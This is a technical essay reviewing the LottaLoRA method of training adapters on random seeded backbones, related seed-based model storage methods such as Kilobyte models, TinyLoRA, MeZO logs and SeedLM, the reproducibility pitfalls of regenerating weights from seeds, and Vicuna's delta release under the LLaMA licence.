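Hazan and colleagues trained a single rank-4 adapter while rotating among three backbones, each generated from a different seed and paired with a different task. With the backbone from seed 42, the adapter had to recognise the digits 1, 2 and 3. With seed 43 it had to recognise 4, 5 and 6, and with seed 44, 7, 8 and 9. Under each seed, the finished adapter got 97% to 99% of the assigned digits right but wrongly labelled other digits as one of the assigned three. In a second version, the network could also answer "none of these". It then recognised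 93% to 99% of its assigned digits and rejected 95% to 99% of the others. The adapter file was the same for all three tasks, so the user chose the task by choosing the seed.

An adapter trained in the ordinary way, with one seed, still reached 96.3% accuracy at rank 8 when Hazan and colleagues deleted its backbone after training, the same as networks that never had one. The earlier result therefore doesn't prove that adapter and backbone depend on each other.

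The difference probably arises because an adapter trained with three seeds has no other way to tell which digits to recognise, so it has to learn to respond to the backbone. With one seed, the backbone is the same for every image and carries no information about the answer, so the adapter can learn to solve the task without it. A developer who wants the seed to act as a switch has to train the adapter to depend on it. With the ordinary MNIST adapter, someone who lacked the seed could put zeros in its place, so keeping the seed secret would not have stopped them from using the adapter.

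Using the wrong backbone lowered accuracy more than replacing the backbone with zeros. When Hazan and colleagues tested rank-8 adapters for their smallest MNIST network on backbones built from different seeds, average accuracy was 60.0%, compared with about 95% on the original seed. A zero backbone adds nothing to the signal, whereas a new random one adds values the adapter wasn't trained with. Average accuracy was higher, at 85.2%, when B had started from random values instead of zeros.

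Hazan and colleagues suggest that LottaLoRA models may be easier to interpret because everything learned is stored in relatively few numbers. The three-seed adapter shows a limit to this, since someone examining the adapter file alone could not tell which of its three tasks it would perform.

### What lies behind "96–100%"

The paper's main claim is that random backbones with adapters recover 96% to 100% of fully trained performance across nine benchmarks. The chart supporting this range covers only eight, leaving out WikiText, the language-modelling test. The main results for those eight are as follows.

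| Task | Random backbone and adapter | Full training | Share of numbers trained | Pretrained parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 98.4% | 3.7% | no |
| Deaths in intensive care (PhysioNet) | 0.832 | 0.836 | 3.7% | no |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 87.7% | 90.8% | 38.3% | no |
| Molecules active against HIV (MolHIV) | 0.756 | 0.776 | 10.9% | no |
| Subjects of research papers (OGBN-Arxiv) | 70.1% | 71.9% | 35.6% | no |
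| Simulated running robot, prediction error | 0.0271 | 0.0272 | 37.5% | no |
| Species of flowers (Flowers-102) | 94.5% | 96.8% | 1.2% | yes |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.1% | 85.7% | 0.5% | unclear |

The flower result came from a Vision Transformer, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of which pretrained weights it kept. The description of the set-up says that noise replaces the attention matrices and the feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately, and that only the remaining parts are pretrained. The discussion attributes the good result to the learned attention weights, which would make this an ordinary LoRA. Either way, the model relied on pretrained parts. With nothing pretrained, accuracy was 54.3%, about 40 points lower and 56% of the fully fine-tuned score.

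That last comparison puts LottaLoRA at a disadvantage, since the fully fine-tuned model started from pretrained weights. A Vision Transformer trained from scratch on 2,040 flower pictures would probably do badly too, but the paper has no such run.

For the film reviews, the caption of the main results table lists a pretrained backbone, and the text calls the model DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. But the appendix describes a network with three layers, each 256 numbers wide, that takes only its tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens) from DistilBERT. The appendix is easier to believe, because the network has 10.3 million weights and no obvious way to hold those of a much larger model. The 49,681 trained numbers are only enough for the adapters, the output layer and a few other small parts, so the word table must have stayed frozen. It isn't clear whether the table's values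 were random or pretrained.

The other six results are good, and they do come from networks with no pretraining. On the robot task, the rank-32 adapter scored 94.3 when it controlled the simulated robot, compared with 91.9 for full training. But three of the six needed more than a third as many trainable numbers as a full network. At rank 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 61%.

Percentages of a baseline score can also make a method look better than it is. The PhysioNet and MolHIV figures are AUROC scores, which measure how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and random guessing scores 0.5. On MolHIV, the method recovers 97.5% of the baseline score but about 93% of the baseline's improvement over guessing.

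Hazan and colleagues found another problem with the PhysioNet result when they shrank the network. A fully trained version with only 2,210 weights scored 0.831. The rank-1 adapter on the full-sized random backbone trained more numbers, 3,482, and scored practically the same, 0.832. A developer who wanted a small file for this task could therefore have trained a smaller network instead. The experiment also complicates Hazan and colleagues' idea that the lowest sufficient rank measures how complex a task is, because rank 1 was enough on the full-sized network but a network one eighth as wide needed rank 4 to match full training.

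### Language models and file size

WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the task is to predict the next token. Hazan and colleagues trained networks of five sizes from scratch, once in full and once with rank-8 adapters on a random backbone. The sizes below assume two bytes per number and follow from the paper's parameter counts. (For the 300M and 600M adapter models the paper's own size table gives 103 and 105 MB, which doesn't match those counts.)

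| Network | Loss, fully trained | File size | Loss, random backbone | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 5.007 | 5 MB | 5.639 | 4 MB |
| 30M | 3.757 | 57 MB | 4.681 | 24 MB |
| 300M | 3.252 | 602 MB | 4.191 | 65 MB |
| 600M | 3.185 | 1,322 MB | 4.058 | 87 MB |
| 900M | 3.156 | 2,312 MB | 3.950 | 109 MB |

The network labelled 900M actually has 1,212 million weights. With this network, the adapter model's loss was 3.950, which means it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 52 equally likely tokens. The fully trained model's loss was 3.156, equivalent to choosing among 23.

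Hazan and colleagues stress that the 109 MB release is 21 times smaller than the 2,312 MB model. But the two models don't perform equally well, so this ratio is a poor measure of how efficiently the method stores learned information. The fully trained 30M model is a better comparison. It takes up 57 MB, about half as much as the adapter release, and has a lower loss, at 3.757. Storing it with four bits per weight would shrink it to 16 MB, probably with some loss of quality.

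The word table takes up about 102 MB of the 109 MB release, or 94%, because it stores 1,664 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens. The adapter takes up the other 7 MB. A wider network needs a wider word table even if the task and the rank stay the same, so the size of these files grows with the size of the model. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the size of a LottaLoRA release grows with the complexity of the task and not with the size of the model.

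Counting the word table also undermines what the paper calls its central practical result. Hazan and colleagues compare the 900M adapter model with the fully trained 3M model and describe both as having roughly 3 million trained numbers. The adapter model has a much lower loss, which therefore seems to come from its large random backbone. But they count the word table only for the 3M model. With both tables included, the adapter model has 57 million trained numbers and the 3M model has 2.4 million. The fully trained 30M model has 30 million and beats the adapter model.

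Earlier work suggests that the trained word table matters a great deal. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the inside of a transformer random and trained only its embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and numbers. The model could still perform a range of algorithmic tasks. They concluded that some capabilities exist as soon as a model is initialised and need only a learned encoding of the input. On WikiText, raising the adapter's rank from 1 to 8 lowered the 900M model's loss from 4.160 to 3.950. But Hazan and colleagues report no WikiText run with a trained word table and no adapter, so it is unknown how much the rank-1 adapter contributed.

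It is unclear whether a larger random network would close the gap with full training. The difference in loss rose from 0.63 at 3M to 0.94 at 300M, then fell to 0.79 at 900M. Hazan and colleagues expect it to keep falling, but four of the five sizes rest on a single run. The fully trained models may also have had too little data. Each run used about 141 million tokens, which the paper describes as compute-optimal under the Chinchilla rule. That rule is usually summarised as 20 tokens per weight, which would mean about 24 billion tokens for the largest network. With so little text, a fully trained network gains little from extra weights, so the gap would narrow even if random backbones had no special advantage at scale.

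The adapters could also be improved. In these runs, only the attention matrices had adapters, so the feed-forward matrices stayed random. Switching the 300M model to the rank-stabilised scaling rule at rank 32 also lowered its perplexity on unseen text (roughly, the number of equally likely options it is choosing between for each token) from 159.8 to 113.9.

### The cost of training and running it

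Training a weight takes about six arithmetic operations per token: two to compute the output, two to pass the error back to earlier layers, and two to work out how the weight should change. A frozen weight still needs the first four, because the error must pass through it to reach adapters in earlier layers. Freezing therefore saves at most a third of the arithmetic.

Freezing the random weights saves memory during training, because each frozen weight needs only about 2 bytes instead of 16. The total saving is smaller than the theoretical eightfold reduction because training must also store activations, the intermediate values the network computes, and freezing doesn't reduce these. On an H200 GPU, peak memory for the 900M network fell from 29.8 GB to 19.1 GB. Training was no faster than full training for networks of 300M parameters and above, and it was slower for smaller ones.

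These savings are relative to a fully trained network of the same size, but a random network has to be much larger to reach the same loss. Hazan and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the method has no computational advantage on ordinary hardware, in training or in use. By their formula, the 900M adapter run took more than 25 times as much arithmetic as fully training the 30M model that outperformed it. The recipient downloads only the 109 MB file, but still has to regenerate and run a network of 1.2 billion weights.

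They see more promise in specialized chips, though nobody has built one. A random matrix that never changes could be built into the circuit, and if its entries are all +1 or −1, the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. Backbones with two possible values worked on MNIST, and backbones with four worked on film reviews.

### Random backbones in OpenAI's Parameter Golf

A contest in the spring of 2026 tested the same idea under a strict limit on file size. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, contestants had to train the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs, and the code and weights could total no more than 16 MB. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions, so lower was better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, collected all 2,037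 pull requests (proposed changes) to OpenAI's parameter-golf repository on GitHub and counted 1,810 submissions after removing duplicates. OpenAI's baseline scored 1.2244, and the best verified entry scored 1.058.

A random matrix rebuilt from a seed takes up almost none of the 16 MB, and OpenAI's list of requested ideas included "learning adapters on random linear maps". Several people tried this, the first before Hazan and colleagues' paper appeared. *Random Linear Maps + Learned Adapters* (fielding, 2026) made every attention and feed-forward matrix random. *Frozen Random Backbone + Rank-304 LoRA Adapters* (dljr-github) did the same with far larger adapters. *Random Projection + Low-Rank Adapter MLPs* (Ammar12Falah) made only the feed-forward matrices random and trained the attention matrices as usual.

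| Entry | Pull request | Adapter rank | Bits per byte | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fielding | 874 | 16 | 1.93 | 2.4 MB |
| Ammar12Falah | 2030 | 64 | 1.4135 | 8.93 MB |
| dljr-github | 1549 | 304 | 1.3220 | 13.5 MB |
| OpenAI's baseline, fully trained | none | none | 1.2244 | 13.5 MB |

The last two rows compare models of equal size, and the fully trained one scores better. The true gap is probably wider, because dljr-github used several techniques that the baseline lacked, such as storing numbers in six bits and scoring each passage with more of the preceding text. By March 23, fully trained entries with similar additions had reached about 1.12. The adapters also aren't small. At rank 304, an adapter for a square matrix has fewer entries than the matrix itself only if the matrix is more than 608 wide.

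fielding's entry is the most informative about how random networks behave, since it came with a series of further tests. Networks with four or five layers did best in 40 minutes of training, while one with 20 layers learned nothing. Longer training helped, and after 3.75 hours on four H200 GPUs the five-layer model reached 1.607. Three different seeds gave 1.91, 1.93 and 1.94, which is better evidence than the MNIST runs that one random backbone is as good as another, because the task is harder. fielding planned to train an ordinary model of the same 2.4 MB for comparison but had not done so.

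Random weights don't need to be stored because a seed can rebuild them, so fielding also tried giving each layer several alternative feed-forward parts, each with its own seed and adapter. With four alternatives per layer, the model scored 2.29, worse than the simpler model's 1.93, even though it trained for an hour on four GPUs. The extra parts added almost nothing to the file, but they slowed every training step, so the model completed fewer steps in the time available.

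himanshudongre (2026), in *Learning Adapters on Random Linear Maps*, got better results by leaving less of the network to chance. In pull request 1301, freezing nearly all of a six-layer network and adding rank-16 adapters left a gap of about 80% to full training. Freezing only some of the feed-forward matrices, 37% of the weights, and training the rest normally lowered the loss by 2.1% instead and cut the file from 2.4 MB to 1.5 MB. This is the clearest case in the contest of seeded weights saving space at no cost in quality. It didn't hold for a larger network. With 12 layers, the partly frozen model had a loss of 2.8803 and the fully trained one 2.7295, although the latter took up 17.7 MB, over the limit, and the former 7.3 MB.

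In other runs, himanshudongre trained all the weights for a while before freezing some of them, which worked better on the contest's text than freezing them at random values. But weights that have been trained, even briefly, can't be regenerated from a seed, so they have to be stored in the file, which eliminates the saving in file size.

### Whether the adapter becomes portable

Hazan and colleagues argue that LottaLoRA adapters are portable because they work wherever someone rebuilds the same backbone from the same seed, while an ordinary adapter is tied to one pretrained checkpoint. They imagine people exchanging small adapter files for a single published seed, which would serve as a universal base.

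An ordinary adapter also works wherever someone has the same checkpoint, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Both kinds of adapter depend on one particular set of weights, and the drop to 60% on MNIST shows what can happen when a LottaLoRA adapter is used with a different set. But a random backbone's weights are easier to get. Rebuilding them takes only a few lines of text and some computing time, whereas a pretrained base is large and expensive to train, and its owner may restrict or withdraw it. No vendor can replace a random backbone with a new version, so its adapters never have to be transferred to a new base, as ordinary adapters do when a vendor updates its model.

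However, the shared random base contributes no knowledge. Ordinary adapters for a language model can all draw on the grammar and facts in one trained base, but each adapter on a random base has to learn language from scratch, so its developer needs the data and has to pay for the training. Each release also needs its own word table, because training fits the table and the adapter to each other. For the 900M model, people would have to exchange 109 MB files instead of 7 MB ones. They could agree to share one frozen, trained table, but somebody would have to train and publish it, and the adapters would again depend on a trained base.

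## Other models stored as seeds and numbers, and whether they rebuild exactly

LottaLoRA belongs to a family of methods in which the published file holds a seed and some trained numbers, and the recipient's computer generates the rest. Some of these methods replace the pretrained base, but most still require it and use the seed only to make the adapter smaller. All of them depend on the recipient's computer generating the same numbers as the developer's, which a software update or a different processor can prevent.

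### A network in two kilobytes

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Kilobyte Models*, computes all the weights of a small network from a short list of trained numbers, z:

θ = tanh(Rz + c‖z‖² + b)

Here θ is the full list of weights, and R is a table of random numbers with one row per weight and one column per entry of z. The list b holds the random values an ordinary network would start training from. The constant c is so small that its term hardly matters, and tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. If z is (0.2, −0.1) and a weight's row in R is (0.5, −1), the formula adds 0.2 to that weight's starting value before applying tanh. Training changes only z. The seed generates R and b, so the file can omit them.

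For a list of d numbers stored with q bits each, the file size in bytes is

dq/8 + 4 + 8 + 4n

The 4 bytes hold a scaling factor for z and the 8 bytes hold the seed. The last term covers n normalisation parameters, which the formula can't produce and the developer has to store separately. The recipient needs no base model. One network for the MNIST digits had no normalisation parameters, so its file of 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each took up 2,048 + 12 = 2,060 bytes. The network got 98.6% of the digits right. With all 105,866 weights trained in the usual way, the same network got 99.0%. Rounding those weights to 4 bits lowered this to 98.7% and made a file of 52,965 bytes.

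Dhayalkar compares each file only with the same network trained in full, so it is unclear how well an ordinary network with about 4,000 weights would do in the same 2 KB. The method also loses more accuracy on harder tasks. On Covertype, which involves predicting forest type from terrain data, an 8 KB file gave 86.6% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for full training. The method doesn't yet work for transformers, so nobody can store a language model this way.

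For fine-tuning, Dhayalkar replaces b with the weights of a pretrained network (the base) and drops the tanh, so the file describes a change to the base. The recipient therefore needs the base, and the file includes a short hash of it. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The published file sizes imply that this hash is 8 bytes long, which is enough to catch an accidental mix-up. But someone could deliberately make two different bases with the same hash in only about four billion attempts.

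### Adapters built from fixed random matrices

An ordinary LoRA trains both of its thin matrices. VeRA generates them from a seed, freezes them and trains only two lists of scaling factors. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, it trains 4,112 numbers instead of 131,072. NOLA builds each thin matrix as a weighted sum of random matrices and stores only the coefficients. Like LoRA, both methods adjust a pretrained base model, so the recipient needs that model.

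Dhayalkar compared three kinds of adapter for training ResNet-50, a pretrained image model, to recognize 37 breeds of cat and dog. All the adapters below use 4 bits per number.

| Adapter | File size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobyte, 8,192 numbers | 4.1 KB | 88.4% |
| VeRA, rank 16 | 13.9 KB | 87.6% |
| VeRA, rank 1024 | 40.4 KB | 91.4% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.3 KB | 90.8% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 159.7 KB | 92.5% |

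The Kilobyte adapter in the first row has an advantage because Dhayalkar trained it to tolerate the rounding, but rounded the others only after training. When it was also rounded only after training, it scored 86.3%. Making it larger didn't help much, as it reached only 88.9% with 16,384 numbers at full precision.

The smallest adapters come from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix as follows:

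W_new = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W and hold its strongest output directions, their strengths and the matching input directions. P₁, P₂ and so on are small, fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which every adapted matrix in the model can share. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

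The gain from those 26 bytes depends on which starting score is used. In the experiment that gave 91%, the model scored 76% before training. Another comparison, which takes its baseline from earlier work, puts the same model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 trained numbers. Across six maths tests in that comparison, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2%. These results used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. When Morris and colleagues instead trained 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, the model's score on GSM8K was lower, at 83%.

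TinyLoRA's 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which can't hold much mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must already be in the base model. TinyLoRA also depends on the base more closely than LoRA does, because the recipient has to calculate U, Σ and V from the base's weights to use the 13 numbers.

### Fine-tuning stored as a log

A developer can also publish the steps of a training run instead of its result. Ordinary training makes this impractical, because each step computes a separate change for every weight. MeZO, which Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) presented in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, needs just one seed and one measured number per step:

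1. Pick a seed and generate from it a random change z, with one entry for every weight in the model.
2. Add a small multiple of the change, εz, to the weights and measure the loss on some examples.
3. Subtract the same multiple from the original weights and measure the loss again.
4. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2ε. The result, g, shows how steeply the loss rises in the direction of z.
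5. Subtract ηgz from the weights, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a model has four weights and the toy generator with seed 7 supplies the change (−0.25, −0.875, 0, 0.375). If the two losses are 2.02 and 1.98 and ε is 0.1, then g is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, the step adds (0.025, 0.0875, 0, −0.0375) to the weights. Anyone who knows the seed, the value 0.2 and the two settings can repeat the step without seeing the training examples or running the model.

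The log is tiny compared with the change it describes. *ZOCHECK* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs to recover from crashes, with entries of a few tens of bytes each. At 32 bytes per step, a run of 20,000 steps needs a 640 KB log. For a model with 8 billion weights, the delta from that run would take up about 32 GB in the 32-bit format the paper used, and it isn't limited to a low rank. The recipient still needs the exact pretrained weights the run started from, and time to replay it. On a server processor with 128 threads, one step for Qwen3-8B took 6.59 seconds, so 20,000 steps would take nearly 37 hours.

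MeZO also improves models less than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on nine tasks. LLaMA2-7B averaged 51.3 with no fine-tuning, 71.9 with MeZO and 81.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 75.6, 84.5 and 88.4. On both models, MeZO achieved about 70% of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Changing only one well-chosen layer did slightly better than changing them all, with averages of 72.4 and 85.7, and would also make the log much quicker to replay.

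Evolution strategies use several random changes per step. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes 30 altered copies of a model, each from its own seed, and scores their answers. It then adds the 30 changes to the weights, each in proportion to how far its score is above average, and subtracts those that scored below average. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 55.1%. Qiu and colleagues keep the seeds to save GPU memory, but a list of seeds and scores could also be published as a log. It would have 30 seed-score pairs per step, and the recipient would again need the base model.

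### Pretrained weights compressed into seeds

*SeedLM* (Shafipour, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from a finished model and searches for seeds that can produce something close to its weights. It splits each weight matrix into blocks of eight weights and tries all 65,535 possible 16-bit seeds for each block. Each seed generates a random table with eight rows and three columns, and the software finds the three multipliers that bring the weighted sum of the columns closest to the eight weights. It keeps the seed with the smallest error. Each block takes 16 bits for the seed, 12 for the multipliers and 4 for a shared scale, for a total of 32 bits, or 4 bits per weight.

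The compressed model replaces the original, so the recipient needs no separate base. A 70-billion-weight model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, averaged 79.5% on five tests before compression, 78.1% at 4 bits per weight and 74.7% at 3 bits. The recipient can rebuild the compressed weights exactly but can't recover the original ones.

In LottaLoRA and Kilobyte models, the developer can choose almost any seed before training begins, so the seed contains nothing learned. SeedLM instead chooses its seeds to fit trained weights. A 70-billion-weight model has 8.75 billion seeds, which make up half the file and carry part of what the model learned.

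| Method | What the file holds | Pretrained base needed? |
|---|---|---|
| LottaLoRA | one seed, an adapter and other trained parts | no |
| Kilobyte model, trained from scratch | one seed and a list of numbers | no |
| Kilobyte model, fine-tuned | one seed, a list of numbers and a hash of the base | yes |
| VeRA and NOLA | one seed and scaling factors or coefficients | yes |
| TinyLoRA | one seed and as few as 13 numbers | yes |
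| MeZO or evolution strategies log | seeds and measured values for every step | yes |
| SeedLM | a seed, three multipliers and a scale for every eight weights | no |

### Where two reconstructions can differ

Two computers that start from the same seed can end up with different weights, most obviously because they use different random number generators, as PyTorch, JAX and NumPy do. A developer can avoid depending on a framework by describing the generator in full. SeedLM's generator is simple enough for this. It keeps 16 bits, and at each step it shifts them one place and fills the gap with a new bit computed from certain old bits. It uses only whole numbers, so there is no rounding, and a correct program in any language will produce the same sequence.

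The software also has to use the seed in the same way. SeedLM fills its table starting with the first value after the seed, not the seed itself. If a model has many matrices, the software also has to generate the later ones by the same rule. In the toy example, seed 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11 for the first matrix. The second matrix gets 10, 5, 12, 15 if the generator continues, but it is a copy of the first if the generator restarts from the seed. Dhayalkar instead mixes the seed with the number of each block of rows to get a new seed for that block. This lets the recipient generate one block at a time, in any order, but requires them to know the mixing rule.

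Next, the software turns whole numbers into the stated distribution. For a bell curve, it typically uses logarithms, cosines or other functions that computers can only approximate. Two libraries may use different methods, or the same method with different rounding in the last digit. A distribution with only two values, such as +1 and −1, avoids this problem because a single random bit determines each entry. Dhayalkar tried both kinds of random table and found their statistical properties nearly the same.

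Rounding is a bigger problem when reconstruction involves arithmetic after the random draws. Each weight in a Kilobyte model may be the sum of 4,096 products. Computers round after each addition, so two processors that add the products in different orders can get slightly different weights, even if their random tables are identical. Dhayalkar reports that the same seed reproduced the table exactly and that a device-independent generator gave identical bits on every run. But all the experiments ran on one type of GPU, so they don't establish that the finished weights are identical on other hardware.

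The same base, seed and 13 numbers can produce a different TinyLoRA model unless the developer also specifies how to choose the signs of the directions in the singular value decomposition. The decomposition does not fix these signs, because reversing both the input and output directions in a pair leaves the matrix W unchanged. But TinyLoRA's random matrices combine the output direction of one pair with the input direction of another, so if the recipient's software reverses only one of those pairs, that part of the correction changes sign.

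### When JAX changed its numbers

Even within one framework, the same seed may not always generate the same values. In JAX, a random function may return different values in different versions for the same key (JAX's term for a seed), according to the *API compatibility* page. The developers promise only that the values will follow the same distribution. They try to make such changes rarely and they announce them, but without the usual three months' warning. Ordinary arithmetic may also give slightly different results on different accelerators, even within one version.

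This policy suits most research, where one random starting point is as good as another, but not published seeds, because an adapter needs the particular numbers it was trained with.

JAX made such a change in version 0.5.0, released on January 17, 2025, according to its *Change log*. A JAX developer, froystig, had announced in *changes coming to JAX's RNG* that a setting called jax_threefry_partitionable would switch from False to True by default, to generate random numbers faster on several devices at once. The same key would then give different numbers, and froystig warned that this would break code that relied on particular values, such as a model's initial weights.

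A specification that gave only "JAX, default generator, seed 42" would therefore have produced one backbone on January 16 and a different one for anyone who installed the update the next day. Recipients could restore the old numbers by changing the setting, but froystig wrote that the developers would eventually remove that option. A developer who publishes a seed for JAX should state the version and the setting, and preferably include the generator's code.

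### Replaying a log in the right order

MeZO logs are even more sensitive to rounding, because thousands of small operations follow one another. To save memory, the training software changes the model's weights directly. It adds εz, subtracts 2εz to test the opposite direction, and adds εz again to restore the original weights. Because of rounding, these three operations may not cancel out exactly.

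Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits, a weight is 1.00 and εz is 0.004. Adding 0.004 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 0.008 gives 0.992, and adding 0.004 gives 0.996. The weight is now 0.996 instead of 1.00, before the training step has changed it.

Sun and colleagues tested replaying the log in a 16-bit format with a shortcut that skips the three operations and applies only the final update. The resulting weights differed from those of a replay that kept every operation in order, and the difference was larger at each successive length they sampled, from 200 to 800 steps. When their system kept the original order, a run that had crashed and recovered three times had exactly the same weights as one that never stopped. They confirmed this by hashing all the weights after each step.

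The experiment measured differences in weights but not in accuracy. Someone who only replays a finished log might not notice a change in the model's behaviour, because the log fixes the size of every update, so rounding errors can't influence later ones. Rounding errors matter more if training continues from the rebuilt weights, since each new loss then depends on them. Either way, a hash of the result will not match. Sun and colleagues also do not establish whether replays agree across processors with different instruction sets.

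For evolution strategies, even a log of all the seeds and scores may not be enough to rebuild the weights exactly. Qiu and colleagues spread the 30 altered copies over several processes, and each process restores its own copy of the model by subtracting the changes it tested. One main process then applies the final update to its copy and sends the result to the others. The subtraction leaves rounding errors in that copy, so an exact replay would also require a record of which seeds the main process handled.

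### A specification that someone else can follow

The 2 by 2 toy matrix is small enough for a complete specification, which anyone can check by hand:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Architecture | one matrix with 2 rows and 2 columns |
| Generator | multiply by 5, add 3, keep the remainder after dividing by 16 |
| Seed | 7 |
| First value used | the one after the seed |
| Conversion | subtract 8, then divide by 8 |
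| Order | left to right along the top row, then the bottom row |
| Number format | 16-bit floating point, low byte first |
| Software version | none, because the rules above are complete |
| Checksum | Adler-32 of the stored bytes, row by row: 08D101A6 |

The recipient generates 6, 1, 8, 11 and converts them to −0.25, −0.875, 0 and 0.375. In the stated format, these become the eight bytes 0, 180, 0, 187, 0, 0, 0 and 54. Adler-32 is a simple checksum that keeps two running totals. The first starts at 1 and adds each byte, ending at 422. The second starts at 0 and adds the first total after each byte, ending at 2,257. (For longer files, both totals wrap around at 65,521.) In hexadecimal, 2,257 is 08D1 and 422 is 01A6, which together make the published checksum.

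If the developer leaves out a field, the recipient has to guess, and a reasonable guess may be wrong:

| Missing field | Recipient's guess | Top row | Bottom row | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | multiply by 9 | −0.75, −0.375 | −1, −0.625 | 0B9902E6 |
| First value used | the seed itself | −0.125, −0.25 | −0.875, 0 | 0A8D0220 |
| Conversion | divide by 16 | 0.375, 0.0625 | 0.5, 0.6875 | 043F0154 |
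| Order | column by column | −0.25, 0 | −0.875, 0.375 | 075B01A6 |
| Number format | 32-bit | −0.25, −0.875 | 0, 0.375 | 1CEB035C |

If the recipient fills the matrix column by column and attaches the rank-1 LottaLoRA adapter from the earlier example, the layer outputs (2.75, 5.125) for the signal (1, 0) instead of the correct (2.75, 6). The software gives no error message because the matrix has the right shape, so the recipient can detect the mistake only with the checksum.

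In the last row of the table, the matrix is correct but the checksum differs, because the same four numbers take sixteen bytes in the 32-bit format. A mismatch therefore doesn't show how serious the difference is. It could come from a completely different backbone, a rounding difference in a single weight, or another way of storing the same values. To help recipients tell these apart, the developer can also publish a few test inputs with the expected outputs and an acceptable margin of error.

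For a real release, the developer should replace Adler-32 with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, because an attacker can easily construct different data with the same Adler-32 checksum. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashing each of 200 matrices separately adds only 6.4 KB and lets the recipient see which matrix doesn't match. The adapter file needs its own hash. A match confirms that the recipient has the same numbers as the developer, but not who produced them.

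The other methods need additional fields. TinyLoRA needs the hash of the base and the rule for choosing signs. A MeZO log needs the hash of the base, the learning rate, the value of ε, the numerical format and the exact order of operations. The developer could add a hash of the weights every thousand steps, so that a recipient can detect a failed replay before it finishes.

A developer can also keep an ordinary copy of the regenerated weights. It takes far more space than the release, but if the original software stops working and nobody can reproduce the numbers it generated, that copy may be the only way to run the model.

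## How open-weight releases have already split models

Developers were publishing models in parts years before LottaLoRA. In the spring of 2023, several groups had fine-tuned LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Because of LLaMA's licence, they wanted to share their results without sharing LLaMA itself, so they published only the difference between their weights and the original ones. Licences still affect what a developer can do with an adapter. Developers later split models for other reasons too, including storage costs and companies wanting to keep control of their base models.

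### Vicuna and the LLaMA licence

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA to approved researchers and government organisations. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* let recipients copy, distribute and modify the model "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", although people often describe it as a ban on redistribution. The licence was personal, so recipients couldn't pass these rights on. A university group that put a fine-tuned LLaMA on a public website would have been giving it to people who had no licence from Meta and might use it for business.

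The Vicuna Team (2023), researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and other universities who published as LMSYS, had this problem with Vicuna, a chatbot they announced on March 30. They trained LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, which took one day on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300. Training LLaMA-13B itself had taken 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as many as this extra training. In an informal 80-question test judged by GPT-4, the extra training raised the model's score from 513 to 694 out of 800.

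To publish Vicuna without LLaMA's weights, LMSYS subtracted one set from the other. With only four weights, the arithmetic might look like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Vicuna | 0.53 | −0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Delta (Vicuna minus LLaMA) | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

LMSYS published only the delta, which is the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who already had LLaMA's weights could add the delta to get Vicuna. Publishing Vicuna's weights as well would have revealed LLaMA's, because anyone could have subtracted the delta to recover them.

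LMSYS released Vicuna-13B as a delta "to comply with the LLaMA model license", according to the instructions in FastChat, its software library. The delta did not save storage space, since the first of its three files alone takes up 9.95 GB. Adding it to LLaMA-13B required about 60 GB of memory, or less than 16 GB with a slower option that used the disk.

LMSYS presumably reasoned that each user would get LLaMA from Meta under their own licence, and that LMSYS would supply only its own changes. The licence gave this reasoning limited support, because its restrictions also covered derivative works and nobody can compute the delta without LLaMA's weights. If the delta was itself a derivative work, LMSYS was still distributing one to the public. Releasing only the delta did avoid the more obvious problem of distributing a working copy of Meta's model.

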